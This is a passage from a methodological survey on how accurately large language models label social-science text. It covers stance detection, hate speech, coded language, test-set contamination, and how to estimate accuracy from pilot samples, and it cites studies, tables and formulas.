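Accuracy also varies with the kind of subject. *MSME* (2025) describes a method in which a language model takes the roles of several experts before choosing a stance. With GPT-3.5, the method reached an F1 of 85.1 on texts about individual politicians and 68.5 on posts about complicated events from the Chinese platform Weibo. A stronger model added one point on the politicians and five on the events. The two datasets also differ in language, so the kind of subject isn't the only possible cause of the gap.

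Newer models do much better on unfamiliar targets. *Zero-Shot Conversational Stance Detection* (2025) introduced the Chinese conversation dataset and reported a best macro-F1 of 43.8. A year later, GPT-5.6 scored 73.6 without fine-tuning. It confused support with opposition on only 35 of 2,584 texts, about 5% of its errors. Nearly all its other errors involved the neutral class, which is also the hard one in vaccine stance.

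Models may also do worse on recent events, because they may know nothing about them. The clearest evidence is still the drop in accuracy that Gilardi and colleagues found on newer tweets about content moderation. Lee's results also fit this explanation. The Llama models came out in 2024, a year before Trump posted the tattoo picture, and with generic labels, six of the seven zero-shot models scored lowest, or tied for lowest, on immigration. But the immigration comments also discuss that picture, which no model saw, and this could equally explain the low scores.

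### Coded words and slang

People who want to avoid moderators or speak only to insiders often use coded words. In Chinese restaurant reviews, a phrase that literally reads "newspaper eat" stands for "not tasty" because the two Chinese phrases sound alike when spoken quickly. A model that takes the words literally will miss the complaint.

Researchers have mostly tested whether models can spot coded language, and less often how much it lowers their scores on another task. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026) tested whether five models could tell if a review contained coded language, given a definition and some examples in the prompt. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the best F1. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught the most coded reviews but raised more false alarms, and the small Qwen2.5-7B had the highest precision. How much either tendency lowers accuracy depends on the mix of texts, as with hate speech.

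A model may also have learned what a coded term means but not use that meaning until the prompt calls for it. *IYKYK* (2025), a study of extremist slang, describes an experiment by Mendelsohn and colleagues (2023) with a glossary of 300 dogwhistles, which are phrases that sound harmless to most people but carry a hateful message for insiders. The model explained the hidden meanings better when the prompt defined the term "dogwhistle", although the definition did not explain any particular phrase.

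Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Forms*, found something similar on 2,000 posts from TikTok and Bluesky. They wrote a list of ways people disguise words and put it in the prompt. All three models they tested detected coded language better with this list than with no list or with any of four older lists by researchers. Such a list has an advantage over a glossary because new slang can disguise words in a way the list already covers.

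Models also do better when told whom a text is about. *Decoding Islamophobic Discourse* (2025) cites an earlier study in which information about the targeted community and the type of hate raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and other models by 20–30%. Someone has to supply that information, though, and if it comes from the dataset's annotators, it may reveal that they found the text hateful, which could inflate the gain.

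### Specialist fields

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (Tseng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on five tasks that experts in finance, law and biomedicine had labelled, with 200 texts per task. The prompt included the experts' full guidelines. The table shows the percentage accuracy of the four models without built-in reasoning.

| Task | Field | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o |
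|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REFinD | Finance | 64.0 | 63.5 | 59.0 | 67.5 |
| FOMC | Finance | 63.0 | 66.5 | 71.5 | 68.5 |
| CUAD | Law | 83.5 | 84.0 | 86.5 | 84.5 |
| FoDS | Law | 47.0 | 43.0 | 47.0 | 44.5 |
| CODA-19 | Biomedicine | 63.5 | 69.5 | 79.5 | 74.0 |

The highest and lowest scores both come from law, about 40 points apart, and all four models do better on the same law task. Legal vocabulary can't explain that gap unless it is much harder in one task than in the other. Tseng and colleagues suspect that models misread specialised guidelines, because asking them to reason step by step lowered each model's average accuracy by 0.4 to 1.7 points. The study has no comparison with ordinary texts or with other experts working from the same guidelines, so the low score on FoDS could also come from ambiguous categories.

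Agreement between human annotators can also vary by subject. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues, 2026), language students marked which sentences in TED talks on eleven subjects express an evaluation. Pairs of students agreed moderately well on education, entertainment, politics and technology (a kappa above 0.5) and much less on history and psychology. On entertainment, though, the students agreed poorly with a trained linguist.

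A different pair of students labelled each subject, and Imamovic and colleagues think the choice of students affected the results, so differences between subjects may not come from the subject matter alone. They also name weak English, tiredness and unfamiliar topics as causes. They report the models' scores by type of evaluation, not by subject, so their study can't show whether history and psychology are hard for models too.

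### Knowledge that is not in the text

Shrestha (2026), in *When Do LLMs Actually Help With Data Quality?*, compared GPT-4o-mini with simple rules on two tasks with product listings. In the first, the model judged whether listings from two shops described the same product. A rule that counted shared words had an F1 of 0.950 and the model 0.948, so the model's wider knowledge gave it no advantage.

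The second task was to find listings with the wrong manufacturer. The rule flagged every listing whose title didn't contain the manufacturer's name, and had an F1 of 0.721. It wrongly flagged "ZoneAlarm Anti-Spyware", which Zone Labs makes, and "SYMC Backup Exec", where SYMC is Symantec's stock ticker. GPT-4o-mini recognised both and had an F1 of 0.833. Its errors were mostly on small, unfamiliar publishers, whose names it accepted as plausible.

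The model's accuracy partly depended on how well known the companies were. Accuracy should likewise differ between a stance task about a famous politician and one about a local councillor, although Shrestha didn't test that. Half of the listings in the manufacturer test had the name of another company picked at random from the dataset, which makes most of these wrong names easier to catch than real errors would be.

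Adding the missing knowledge to the prompt often helps. *Read Between the Lines* (2025), a benchmark of political leaning in Bangla news, cites a study by Sucu and colleagues (2025) in which information about the writer improved stance accuracy on a political forum by 17.5% to 38.5%. This information carries the same risk as the extra posts that Xiao and colleagues supplied. If a user's other posts show that he is a Republican, the model may infer his view of gun control without using what he wrote about it. This may raise the score while making the labels useless for a researcher who wants to know how often people depart from their party.

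### Languages other than English

Most of the tests described so far use English texts. In *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?*, Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar (2026) had 17 models sort 5,000 Bangla comments into five kinds of hateful content and "not hateful". They conclude that models still struggle with hate speech in Bangla. Llama 3.3 (70B) had an F1 of about 0.44, which looks poor, but its kappa with the human labels was about 0.75, as high as the agreement between Lee's two annotators.

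Both figures can be right if the F1 is a macro average and the model does well on the common labels but is nearly always wrong on the rare ones. The labels also overlap, since they include "offensive", "harmful" and "harassment". When Hasan and colleagues removed labels one by one, scores rose, most of all when they dropped "offensive". Much of the difficulty may therefore come from the categories and would appear in any language.

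The study has no English version, but Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, ran two of its models on English tweets. Mistral 7B had a macro-F1 of 0.62 on hate speech, and Qwen2.5 7B had 0.66. On the Bangla comments, Mistral had an F1 of about 0.24 and a kappa of about 0.14, while Qwen had an F1 of about 0.41 and a kappa of about 0.68. The models are the same size and nearly equal in English, so Mistral's much lower scores in Bangla probably have to do with how little Bangla it learned. The datasets differ in more than language, though, so the four-point English gap is only a rough baseline.

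Newer models can cope well with at least some other languages. On English texts from the VAST dataset, the five models Li and colleagues tested scored between 73.8 and 78.1 in macro-F1. On the Chinese conversations, GPT-5.6 scored 4 points lower and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 2 points lower, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell by 17 and Qwen3.8-Flash by 21. The more likely cause of the two larger drops is the conversational format, in which "Exactly" can mean support or opposition depending on the previous speaker. Poor Chinese is an unlikely explanation because DeepSeek and Qwen come from Chinese companies. GPT-5.6 and Claude also received many texts in one request, so they may have gained some context from neighbouring ones.

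### A model's own political leaning

Researchers have given many models political questionnaires, and most score left of centre. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) reviews this work, including a study in which Rozado (2024) gave eleven such tests to 24 models. *Large Means Left* (2025) found that larger models lean further left and that the leaning changes with the language of the questions.

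A model with a political leaning may still label other people's opinions correctly. According to the review, researchers measure the leaning with questionnaires made for people, not with practical tasks. A person with strong views on abortion can usually still tell which side a tweet is on. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) also cites earlier work to caution that a model whose political answers change with the wording of the question may not understand the issue. GPT-3.5 may be an example. In the Bangla study, it changed 31% of its labels depending on whether the prompt cast it as a journalist, and its agreement with the human labels was low either way.

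If a leaning affected stance labels, the errors should favour one side. Kotte's test on 280 tweets about abortion comes closest to checking this. By the reference labels, 67.5% of the tweets were against legal abortion, 16.4% were in favour and 16.1% were neither. Mistral and Qwen labelled only 43.9% as against, and Zephyr 7B labelled 27.9%.

The missing tweets went mostly to "none". A left-leaning model could also miss these tweets, but if the models were reading their own views into the texts, one would expect the tweets to go to "favor". Kotte calls this neutrality bias and thinks training for caution may cause it. The three models differ in too many ways to test that. A prompt that stressed safety moved Mistral further from the reference share (to 37.1%) and Qwen slightly closer (to 46.1%).

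Two other findings weaken the case for a political cause. In the study by Liyanage and colleagues, GPT-4 had particular trouble with tweets in favour of legal abortion, the opposite of what a left-wing bias would predict. Kotte's tweets also appear to come from the collection in which Xiao and colleagues found supporters of abortion rights wrongly labelled as opponents, so the true share of opponents is probably below 67.5%.

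Whatever its cause, this tendency lowers accuracy by an amount that depends on the class mix, as with neutral vaccine tweets. Zephyr must have missed at least 59% of the tweets against legal abortion, which lowered its accuracy by about 40 points. Missing the same share would lower its accuracy by about 12 points on a subject that only 20% of writers oppose.

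## Are some high scores due to test data seen in training?

A model can also score well on a dataset because it saw that dataset in training. Companies train language models on web text, and researchers post labelled datasets on the web. If a model's training data include texts or labels from a test set, the score partly measures memory. This problem, called contamination, could make a dataset from 2016 look easier than one from last month, even if the two are equally difficult for a model that has seen neither.

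Suppose a model would get a share $a$ of the texts right without any memory of them, and recalls the correct label for a share $m$ of the rest. Its accuracy is

$$a + m(1-a)$$

A model with a true accuracy of 0.60 that recalls a quarter of the labels it would otherwise miss scores 0.70.

### Texts, labels or only the paper

A model may have seen the test texts alone, the texts with their labels, or only the paper that describes the task. Tweets are online before anyone labels them, so a model may well have seen a test tweet without its label. Labelled copies come from the dataset itself and spread when other datasets reuse them. For example, *HateModerate* (2023), a test of hate speech detectors, notes that the starting data for *Learning from the Worst* include Waseem's tweets.

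Test data leaks into training data far more for some datasets than for others. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) found signs of contamination in 1.1% of the questions in Winogrande, a dataset written from scratch, and in 45.8% of those in C-Eval, a collection of exam questions. In most cases the answer had leaked along with the question.

A dataset's paper contains few if any of the test answers, but it names and defines the categories. A model that had learned Waseem and Hovy's eleven criteria from their paper would have an advantage in classifying their tweets that it wouldn't have if the criteria were unpublished.

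In *CoreEval*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) deliberately leaked test sets to measure how much scores would rise. They fine-tuned eight open models on each task's training set, with and without the labelled test set added. Adding it raised macro-F1 by 5 to 12 points on stance, 5 to 14 on irony and 3 to 9 on emotion. Leaking the test texts without labels changed scores on these three tasks by less than one point. An accidental leak would probably raise scores less than the labelled one did, because these models were fine-tuned on the whole test set shortly before the test.

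Models can also use memorised answers when questions are reworded, so rewriting a test set doesn't reliably remove contamination. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) invented coding problems whose answers depended on arbitrary facts, and trained two copies of each model, each on the facts for a different half of the problems. With 32 repetitions of each training record, accuracy rose from about 25%, the level of guessing, to 28–36%. The gain was nearly the same when Singh paraphrased the problems.

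### Asking a model to finish the text

*Time Travel in LLMs* (Golchin and Surdeanu, 2023) tests whether a model saw a dataset in training by giving it the dataset's name, an item's label and the start of the item's text, then asking it to complete the text exactly. In the version that worked best, GPT-4 compares ten completions with the originals and flags the dataset if at least one matches exactly or at least two nearly match. This method agreed with human judges in 92% to 100% of cases. It flagged AG News, a collection of news articles sorted by topic, when GPT-4 was the model being tested. The study did not cover hate speech or stance.

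An exact match is good evidence that the model saw the text, but Li and Flanigan (2023) point out in *Task Contamination* that it may have seen the text without the label. A widely shared tweet could also match because it appears on many websites.

A model's failure to complete a test example from memory is even weaker evidence about whether it saw the example in training. *When Large Language Models Know the Table* (2025) found that models could reproduce almost nothing from two of the most widely used tabular datasets. With hate speech, a model might also fail the test because it declines to write out a hateful tweet.

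Other tests use the probability a model assigns to a text, which tends to be higher if the text was in its training data. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, tried this on a pair of models, one of which had test items planted in its training data. A detector ranked a planted item above an unplanted one 52 to 56% of the time when the item was planted once, and 97 to 100% of the time when it was planted 64 or 256 times. Guessing would give 50%. These tests can therefore find datasets that were repeated many times in training but will miss most items that appeared only once.

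Wei and colleagues suggest that developers plant some test items on purpose, use them to calibrate a detector, and then estimate the uncontaminated accuracy as

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left[p_i q_i + (1-p_i)\,y_i\right]$$

Here $p_i$ is the estimated probability that the model saw item $i$ in training, $q_i$ is the probability that it would have been right without having seen it, and $y_i$ is 1 if the model was right and 0 if not. Only the developer can do this, so it doesn't help a social scientist who is testing someone else's model.

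### Before and after the training cutoff

A dataset released after a model's training cutoff, the date when its training data end, should be free of contamination. Li and Flanigan compared 12 models from the GPT-3 era on 16 classification datasets. The models beat the majority baseline, which always gives the most common label, much more often on datasets released before their cutoff. In 51 pairs of a model and a dataset, the dataset came out after the cutoff and the model couldn't produce examples of the task. The model beat the baseline by a statistically significant margin in only one of these pairs.

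Fine-tuned models did equally well on the old and new datasets, so the new ones were no harder in general. But this result is weak evidence about current models, which often do well on newly labelled data, as GPT-4 did on Annan and colleagues' vaccine posts.

Even a dataset with a late release date may have appeared in a model's training data. Before publishing FOMC, a financial dataset, its creators tested GPT-3 models on it, and Li and Flanigan suspect that OpenAI then trained on those queries.

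A drop after the cutoff can also have other causes. In *Can Large Language Models Reason About Complex Execution Paths?* (2025), a study of programming tasks, OpenAI's o3-mini did worse on problems from after its cutoff. But so did three models with later cutoffs, and the newer problems were longer. The drop is therefore more informative when compared with that of a control, such as a model fine-tuned separately on each dataset:

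$$D = (Z_{\text{old}} - Z_{\text{new}}) - (F_{\text{old}} - F_{\text{new}})$$

If a zero-shot model had memorised an old dataset, its score relative to a trained control's should be lower on new data. *Exploring Graph Learning Tasks with Pure LLMs* (2025) made this comparison for sorting scientific papers by subject. With the simplest prompt, Llama 2 (13B) scored 55.2% on the old papers and 57.7% on the new ones, while a trained control fell from 69.9% to 65.3%. Llama 2 therefore gained about 7 points relative to the control, which is no sign of contamination.

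The six social media tasks in Mu and colleagues' study allow a rough version of this test. GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021, and the bragging and sarcasm datasets came out in 2022. GPT-3.5 trailed the fine-tuned BERT by an average of 4.6 points of macro-F1 on those two datasets and 5.0 points on the four older ones. If GPT-3.5 had memorised labels from the older datasets, it should have come closer to BERT on them. Six tasks are too few to rule out a small effect.

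### When the topic has changed too

New data usually cover new subjects, which can lower scores even without contamination. Gilardi and colleagues found an 11-point drop on newer tweets about content moderation, which is about as large as the biggest gain from leaked stance labels in Zhao and colleagues' experiment. The size of a drop therefore can't show whether new subjects or contamination caused it.

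A fine-tuned control doesn't fully solve this, because it learns the new vocabulary from its training examples and the zero-shot model doesn't. A change of topic alone could therefore make $D$ positive, so a positive $D$ is only weak evidence of a large contamination effect. A $D$ near zero is good evidence against one.

Zhao and colleagues rewrote old test sets with facts from recent news. Across five tasks, zero-shot scores fell by an average of 3.6 points for eight open models and 5.4 points for GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Scores fell markedly on stance and emotion. They suggest this may be because the models had seen the original tweets or because the new facts changed how the texts express stance and emotion.

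Their leak experiment offers some support for the second explanation. Irony was among the tasks that gained most from leaked labels, yet they don't list it among the tasks with a marked decline. The rewriting may also have introduced errors. Five researchers checked 50 rewritten texts per task and rated 96% of the stance texts and 94% of the emotion texts as accurate.

### ChatGPT and the stance benchmarks

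*Can we trust the evaluation on ChatGPT?* (Aiyappa, An and colleagues, 2023) raised the best-known suspicion of contamination in stance detection. Another team had tested ChatGPT in December 2022 on two public sets of tweets, SemEval-2016 and P-Stance. OpenAI trained ChatGPT partly on users' prompts, so testing the model on a dataset could add that dataset to its training data. Aiyappa and colleagues repeated the test on later versions to see whether scores had risen.

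On three SemEval targets (Hillary Clinton, feminism and abortion), the average macro-F1, excluding the neutral class, was 70.0 in the first test, 78.7 for the version of January 30, 2023, and 71.9 for the version of February 13. On P-Stance, the February version scored 0.3 points higher than the first version tested.

If the December queries had caused the rise, it would probably have lasted longer than two weeks, although Aiyappa and colleagues note that models can forget earlier training. A change in how they ran the tests may also have affected the scores, since they entered many tweets into the same chat in January but opened a new chat for each tweet in February. The December prompts also contained no labels, and texts without labels barely raised scores in Zhao and colleagues' experiment. Labels could still have come from other users or from OpenAI's annotators. Aiyappa and colleagues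 conclude that they can neither prove nor disprove a leak.

### Paper titles in the prompt

Mu and colleagues asked their two models whether they knew the papers behind the rumour and sarcasm datasets. GPT-3.5 replied that it knew the 2017 rumour paper and described the task. It listed three labels for a rumour's truth, which aren't in the paper's title, but not the four stance labels that Mu and colleagues were testing. When asked about the 2022 sarcasm paper, it replied that its training ended in September 2021. LLaMA-OA replied that it knew the rumour paper and described both papers, but mostly by restating their titles, which were in the questions.

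They then put the paper's title in the classification prompt. The table gives GPT-3.5's accuracy with the title in the prompt and with only the instruction before the tweet.

| Task | Dataset published | With title | Without title |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 2016 | 71.7% | 70.4% |
| Rumour stance | 2017 | 40.2% | 51.5% |
| Complaints | 2019 | 87.1% | 89.7% |
| Vaccine stance | 2021 | 66.2% | 72.4% |
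| Bragging | 2022 | 79.8% | 84.3% |
| Sarcasm | 2022 | 52.8% | 62.9% |

Accuracy was higher with the title only on hate speech, probably because the wording of the question also changed. The prompt with the title asked whether a tweet was "hateful", while the one without it asked whether the tweet was "offensive". When the prompt used "hateful" without the title, GPT-3.5 scored 73.9%, higher than with the title. The title also lowered accuracy on the two 2022 datasets, whose papers GPT-3.5 is unlikely to have seen, so the title may have distracted the model.

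These results don't rule out contamination, because a model that had memorised labelled tweets might recall them without the title. Mu and colleagues suspect that the models were trained on the papers, perhaps with some labelled examples, but could not confirm that the datasets were in the training data.

### Llama-3 and HateCheck

Melis and colleagues suspect that Llama-3 saw HateCheck in training because it did best on that test when the prompt contained no definition of hate speech, as one might expect if it had memorized the answers. But Llama-3 also did best without a definition on Measuring Hate Speech, so a simpler explanation is that it labels too much text as hate speech, a tendency that definitions often made worse.

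Llama-3's errors also suggest that it had not seen much of the test data in training. Given no definition, it still got nearly half of HateCheck's misleading harmless texts wrong, which a model that remembered the labels would not do. A comparison with Flan-T5, which had not seen these datasets, is inconclusive because Llama-3 led by 12.6 points on HateCheck but also by 11.1 on Learning from the Worst and 1.7 on Measuring Hate Speech.

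### How much of the variation could contamination explain?

Contamination can't plausibly explain the largest gaps between tasks. If complaints and rumour stance were equally hard for GPT-3.5, contamination could explain the 30-point accuracy gap only if the model remembered the labels of nearly three quarters of the complaint tweets it would otherwise have got wrong. In Singh's experiment, the corresponding figure was between 4% and 14%, although Singh applied the extra training at less than half strength. The complaints are also easy for models that can't have seen the test tweets, such as the word-count model, which got 81% of them right.

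Scores also vary widely on data with new labels, which no model could have memorised. Puschmann and Meyer's German news articles are one example. For vaccine stance, Annan and colleagues and Sabbaghan and colleagues each made their own labels, and the two studies' best models scored far apart.

Smaller gaps between tasks are less reliable, because a leak that raised accuracy by five points on one task could create or hide the 3.6-point difference between hate speech and vaccine stance in Mu and colleagues' results. Contamination may also account for some of the gains between 2023 and 2026, because Ibrahim and Zaki reused test items that had been public for years. It is unlikely to explain most of the 27-point gain on implicit hate, which is more than twice the largest gain from leaked labels on stance. The best scores on empathy and emotion fell over the same period, although those test items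 were just as public.

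## Can accuracy on a new task be predicted before it is measured?

Before labelling any data, a researcher has a few clues to how accurately a model will classify it, such as the kind of task, the number of classes, the model's stated confidence and how often several models give the same answer. Each of these can warn of low accuracy, but the evidence for them is too weak to replace labelling a sample by hand.

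The broadest evidence comes from *Large Language Model Hacking*, which used 18 models to produce 13 million labels for 37 tasks from 21 published studies. The models ranged from the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 to GPT-4o. The researchers mainly tried to predict the risk of a wrong statistical conclusion, though, rather than accuracy.

### Wrong labels and wrong conclusions

Social scientists often label texts in order to compare groups, such as the manifestos of two parties. To test whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones, the researchers fitted

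$$\ln\frac{P(y=1)}{1-P(y=1)} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x$$

where $y$ is 1 for a right-wing statement and $x$ is 1 for a Conservative manifesto. They fitted it once with the human labels and once with a model's labels, and checked each time whether $\beta_1$ differed from zero at the usual 5% significance level. They did this for 2,361 such comparisons, or hypotheses, with at least five prompts per task, which took 1.4 million regressions.

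A model's labels can mislead in three ways. They can show a difference where the human labels show none (a Type I error), miss one that the human labels show (Type II), or reverse its direction (Type S). The risk combines the three rates:

$$\text{risk} = \frac{\text{Type I} + \text{Type II} + \text{Type S}}{2}$$

The first rate applies to hypotheses without a real difference and the other two apply to hypotheses with a real difference, so the risk is an average over the two groups. Random labels would give a risk of 53%, almost all from missed differences. The risk was 31% for GPT-4o and 50% for the smallest Llama.

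An accurate model can still give misleading results, depending on where its errors fall. Suppose a researcher compares 1,000 tweets by men with 1,000 by women, and 20% of the tweets in each group oppose vaccination. A model whose only errors are wrongly labeling 100 of the men's tweets as "anti" is 95% accurate. But it estimates opposition at 30% for men and 20% for women, a highly significant difference that doesn't exist. A model with 400 errors that affect both groups equally is only 80% accurate but shows no difference.

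On one task with essays, some combinations of model and prompt reached a weighted F1 of 0.93 with a risk of 50%. On a task that sorted tweets by relevance, other combinations reached 0.96 with a risk of 16%.

The often-quoted range of risks, from 5% for humour to over 65% for ideology and framing, reflects differences between models as well as between tasks. The table separates the two for seven of the tasks.

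| Task (classes) | Lowest risk of any model | GPT-4o | Highest risk of any model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humour (2) | 2% | 2% | 37% |
| Stance on climate (3) | 17% | 23% | 58% |
| Stance in Gilardi and colleagues' tweets (3) | 22% | 25% | 55% |
| Hate speech (3) | 26% | 26% | 56% |
| Political leaning of tweets (2) | 28% | 30% | 66% |
| Implicit hate (6) | 34% | 34% | 57% |
| Framing in tweets (10) | 48% | 48% | 67% |

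With GPT-4o, the risk is similar for stance and hate speech, though somewhat higher for implicit hate. There was no vaccine task.

### How much of the risk could the researchers explain?

The researchers fitted a second regression to the 1.4 million results to find out what the risk depended on. Most of the variance it explained came from the hypothesis: 57% from whether the original analysis had found a significant difference, and 10% from how far the result was from the significance threshold. The task accounted for 21%, the weighted F1 for 8%, the model for 2.5% and the prompt choices for about 0.1%.

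These percentages are shares of the variance the regression explained, which was only 15.4% of the total. The task therefore accounts for about 3% of all the variation in whether a conclusion was right, and F1 for about 1%. The researchers point out that a low figure is normal for a yes-or-no outcome and that the regression classified 83% of the results correctly.

But 83% is hardly better than a program that always predicts a correct conclusion. The residual standard error of 0.352 and the explained share of 0.154 imply a total variance of $0.352^2/(1-0.154) \approx 0.146$. A yes-or-no outcome has variance $p(1-p)$, so about 18% of the conclusions were wrong, and always predicting "right" would succeed 82% of the time. (The 18% is below GPT-4o's 31% because the headline figures give every task equal weight, while here a task with many categories supplies many more regressions.)

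The 21% for the task also gives little help in predicting accuracy on a new task. The regression estimated a separate term for each task from that task's results, so a new task has no term until it has been measured. The analysis shows that tasks differ in risk but doesn't identify a feature that a researcher could look up beforehand.

The best and worst prompts for a model differed by more than ten points of weighted F1 on average, so wording matters for accuracy. The prompt's share is tiny, but it covers only what the prompt adds beyond its effect on F1, because the regression already included F1.

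Higher F1 generally went with lower risk within a task, but the correlation ranged from −0.46 for economic ideology in manifestos to −0.02 for factuality.

### Do several models agree?

A researcher can run several models on the same unlabelled texts and count how often they differ. Nakamura and colleagues recommend this as a way to find difficult texts, because models tend to disagree on the ones that divide people. Their measure of disagreement, $2p(1-p)$ with $p$ the share of "yes" answers, is known as Gini impurity. If 7 of 13 models answer "yes" and 6 answer "no", it is

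$$2 \times \frac{7}{13} \times \frac{6}{13} = \frac{84}{169} \approx 0.497$$

which is nearly the maximum of 0.5. With a single dissenter it is 0.14. The value is the chance that two models, each drawn at random from the 13, give different labels.

Disagreement between models limits their average accuracy if every text has one correct label. Suppose two models differ on 20 of 100 texts in a two-class task. On each of those 20, one model must be wrong, so they make at least 20 errors between them, and their average accuracy can't exceed 90%. If 13 models split 7 to 6 on a text, at most 7 are right.

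Agreement between models doesn't guarantee that their answers are correct, because models can make the same mistake. All four models that Wang and Song tested misclassified the same 26 HateCheck texts, and comparing their answers would have suggested that those texts were easy.

There is some direct evidence that models are less accurate on texts where they disagree with each other. In one of Nakamura and colleagues' checks, subject specialists labelled 20 texts. The models matched the specialists' labels 90% of the time on the ten texts where the models agreed most with each other, and 56% of the time on the ten where they agreed least. The sample is tiny, and the specialists matched one another only 60% of the time on those last ten texts, so their labels for them are in doubt.

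The disagreement measure is harder to use for ranking whole tasks. With more than two classes it becomes $1 - \sum_k p_k^2$, where $p_k$ is the share of models that choose class $k$. Its maximum rises from 0.5 with two classes to about 0.67 with three and 0.92 with twelve, so Nakamura and colleagues warn against comparing its values across datasets with different numbers of classes. They also didn't test whether a task's average disagreement predicts a model's accuracy on it.

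### Does one model agree with itself?

A check that takes less work is to give one model the same texts with different prompts and see how much its labels change. Nakamura and colleagues built 64 prompts per task by including or leaving out six components, such as the definition and the classification rules, and tested them on seven open models. They measured the variation in labels with Gini impurity, which is 0 when every prompt produces the same label. On the tasks where people agreed more, Qwen2.5-7B's average impurity was 0.053 on texts where the three coders were unanimous and 0.161 on texts where they split. Five of the other models also varied more on the texts where coders split.

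Mistral 7B's answers varied about as much on texts where annotators agreed unanimously (0.186) as on texts where they split (0.173). An unstable answer can therefore mean that the text is difficult or that the model is weak, and a researcher who tests only one model can't tell which.

Nakamura and colleagues report that repeating the same prompt can also reveal ambiguity, though how informative it is varies. Many researchers set the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its replies, to zero to make results repeatable, and repetition then reveals little.

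Stable answers can still be wrong. GPT-3.5 misclassified 302 of Mu and colleagues' hate speech tweets under all five label names, so changing the name would not have revealed any of these errors.

### Is stated confidence useful?

Researchers can also ask a model how likely its own label is to be right. *Large Language Model Hacking* tested this by showing each model its answer and asking for a number between 0 and 1. A well-calibrated model would be right on about 90% of the texts to which it gave 0.9. The models were not very well calibrated, although GPT-4o did better than the average model on most tasks. Casanova and colleagues' results on toxic comments are another reason to be cautious about confidence scores, because average confidence was highest with a definition from the wrong dataset.

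The researchers also tried using confidence to decide which texts people should label. Results differed minimally between replacing the least confident labels with human ones and replacing labels at random, which suggests that low confidence did not reliably mark errors. Confidence may become more useful once some human labels exist, because a researcher can then learn how the model's stated confidence relates to its actual errors on that task.

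### The number of classes and the kind of task

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, GPT-4o's risk averaged 27% over the 16 two-class tasks and 35% over the 11 tasks with at least five classes. This is a rough comparison, because the paper didn't test the number of classes as a predictor. The two groups overlap a great deal. The risk was 21% for sorting survey answers into 48 issues but 47% for the two-class task of telling fake news from real. The researchers split each task with many classes into yes-or-no comparisons, which probably hides part of the difference between the groups.

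The effect of many classes is clearer on accuracy itself, as Hilbig found lower average scores on complex tasks. But the average for a group of tasks is a poor predictor of accuracy on a single task.

The kind of task is a similarly rough guide to accuracy. Puschmann and Meyer conclude that a task's complexity should determine which model to use, and a researcher can judge complexity in advance. But Hilbig's best scores varied so widely among stance tasks that a researcher who knows only that a task is stance detection still can't predict accuracy well.

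A model's risk on the same task can vary with the texts. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, GPT-4o's risk on a three-class framing task was 24% for news articles, 27% for one set of tweets and 51% for a second set, from 2023. The 51% figure is unreliable because that set has only 150 tweets, but a past result on the same task is still not a safe forecast for new texts.

### How many texts to label

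The remaining option is to measure accuracy on a small pilot sample. If a model gets a share $p$ of $n$ randomly chosen texts right, the 95% interval for its accuracy on the whole collection is approximately

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If a model labels 80 of 100 texts correctly, the standard error is 0.04, so the 95% confidence interval is about 8 points either side, or 72% to 88%. With 320 of 400 correct, it is about 4 points either side, or 76% to 84%. Halving the interval takes four times as many texts, and narrowing it to 2 points either side would take about 1,540.

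In a trial run, Nakamura and colleagues' crowd workers took a median of 10.7 minutes to code 20 texts. At that pace, one person would need about three and a half hours to code 400.

The formula only works if the pilot is a random sample of the texts the researcher wants to classify. If the researcher chooses texts by keyword, drops the ones annotators find difficult, or takes equal numbers from each class, the pilot measures accuracy on a different collection. For example, o4-mini's accuracy on vaccine stance would be 83% on a balanced pilot but about 75% on a mostly neutral collection like Espinosa and Salathé's.

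*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) recommends a balanced sample so that a few common categories don't dominate the evaluation. A balanced sample measures recall on rare classes more precisely, and the researcher can then weight each class by its share of the collection, as long as that share has been estimated from a random sample. But if the rare class is filled with texts that the model has flagged, the pilot can't measure recall, because it will contain none of the cases that the model missed.

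The pilot also needs scoring by class, because a model can have high overall accuracy while missing most of a rare class. If 5% of posts are hateful, a random pilot of 400 would contain only about 20 hateful ones. If the model catches 16 of them, its recall is 80%, but the 95% interval runs from about 58% to 92% (using Wilson's formula, which is more reliable for small samples). A pilot large enough to measure overall accuracy can therefore be far too small to measure recall on hateful posts, which is what a hate speech researcher cares about most.

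Fang and colleagues advise choosing the target score before the test, based on how the labels will be used, and keeping the pilot texts out of the prompt. Picking the best of many prompts on the same pilot also inflates the score. If 20 prompts were each truly 80% accurate and made independent errors, the best would score about 87% on 100 texts by luck. Real prompts share many errors, so the inflation would be smaller, but testing the chosen prompt on fresh texts avoids it.

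Nakamura and colleagues suggest having several people label part of the pilot and comparing the model's agreement with them to their agreement with each other. They also suggest improving the codebook by reviewing the texts on which models disagree. Those texts shouldn't count towards the score, since they are harder than average.

A pilot score can also indicate the risk of a wrong conclusion. Across the tasks in *Large Language Model Hacking*, models that were more accurate on 100 or 1,000 hand-labelled texts had significantly lower risk. Choosing the best model by its score on such a sample cut the risk by about 4 percentage points compared with always using GPT-4o.

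Researchers should choose their model and prompt before looking at their results. For 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference. With only the seven strongest models, the figure was still 70%.

### Correcting results with the labelled sample

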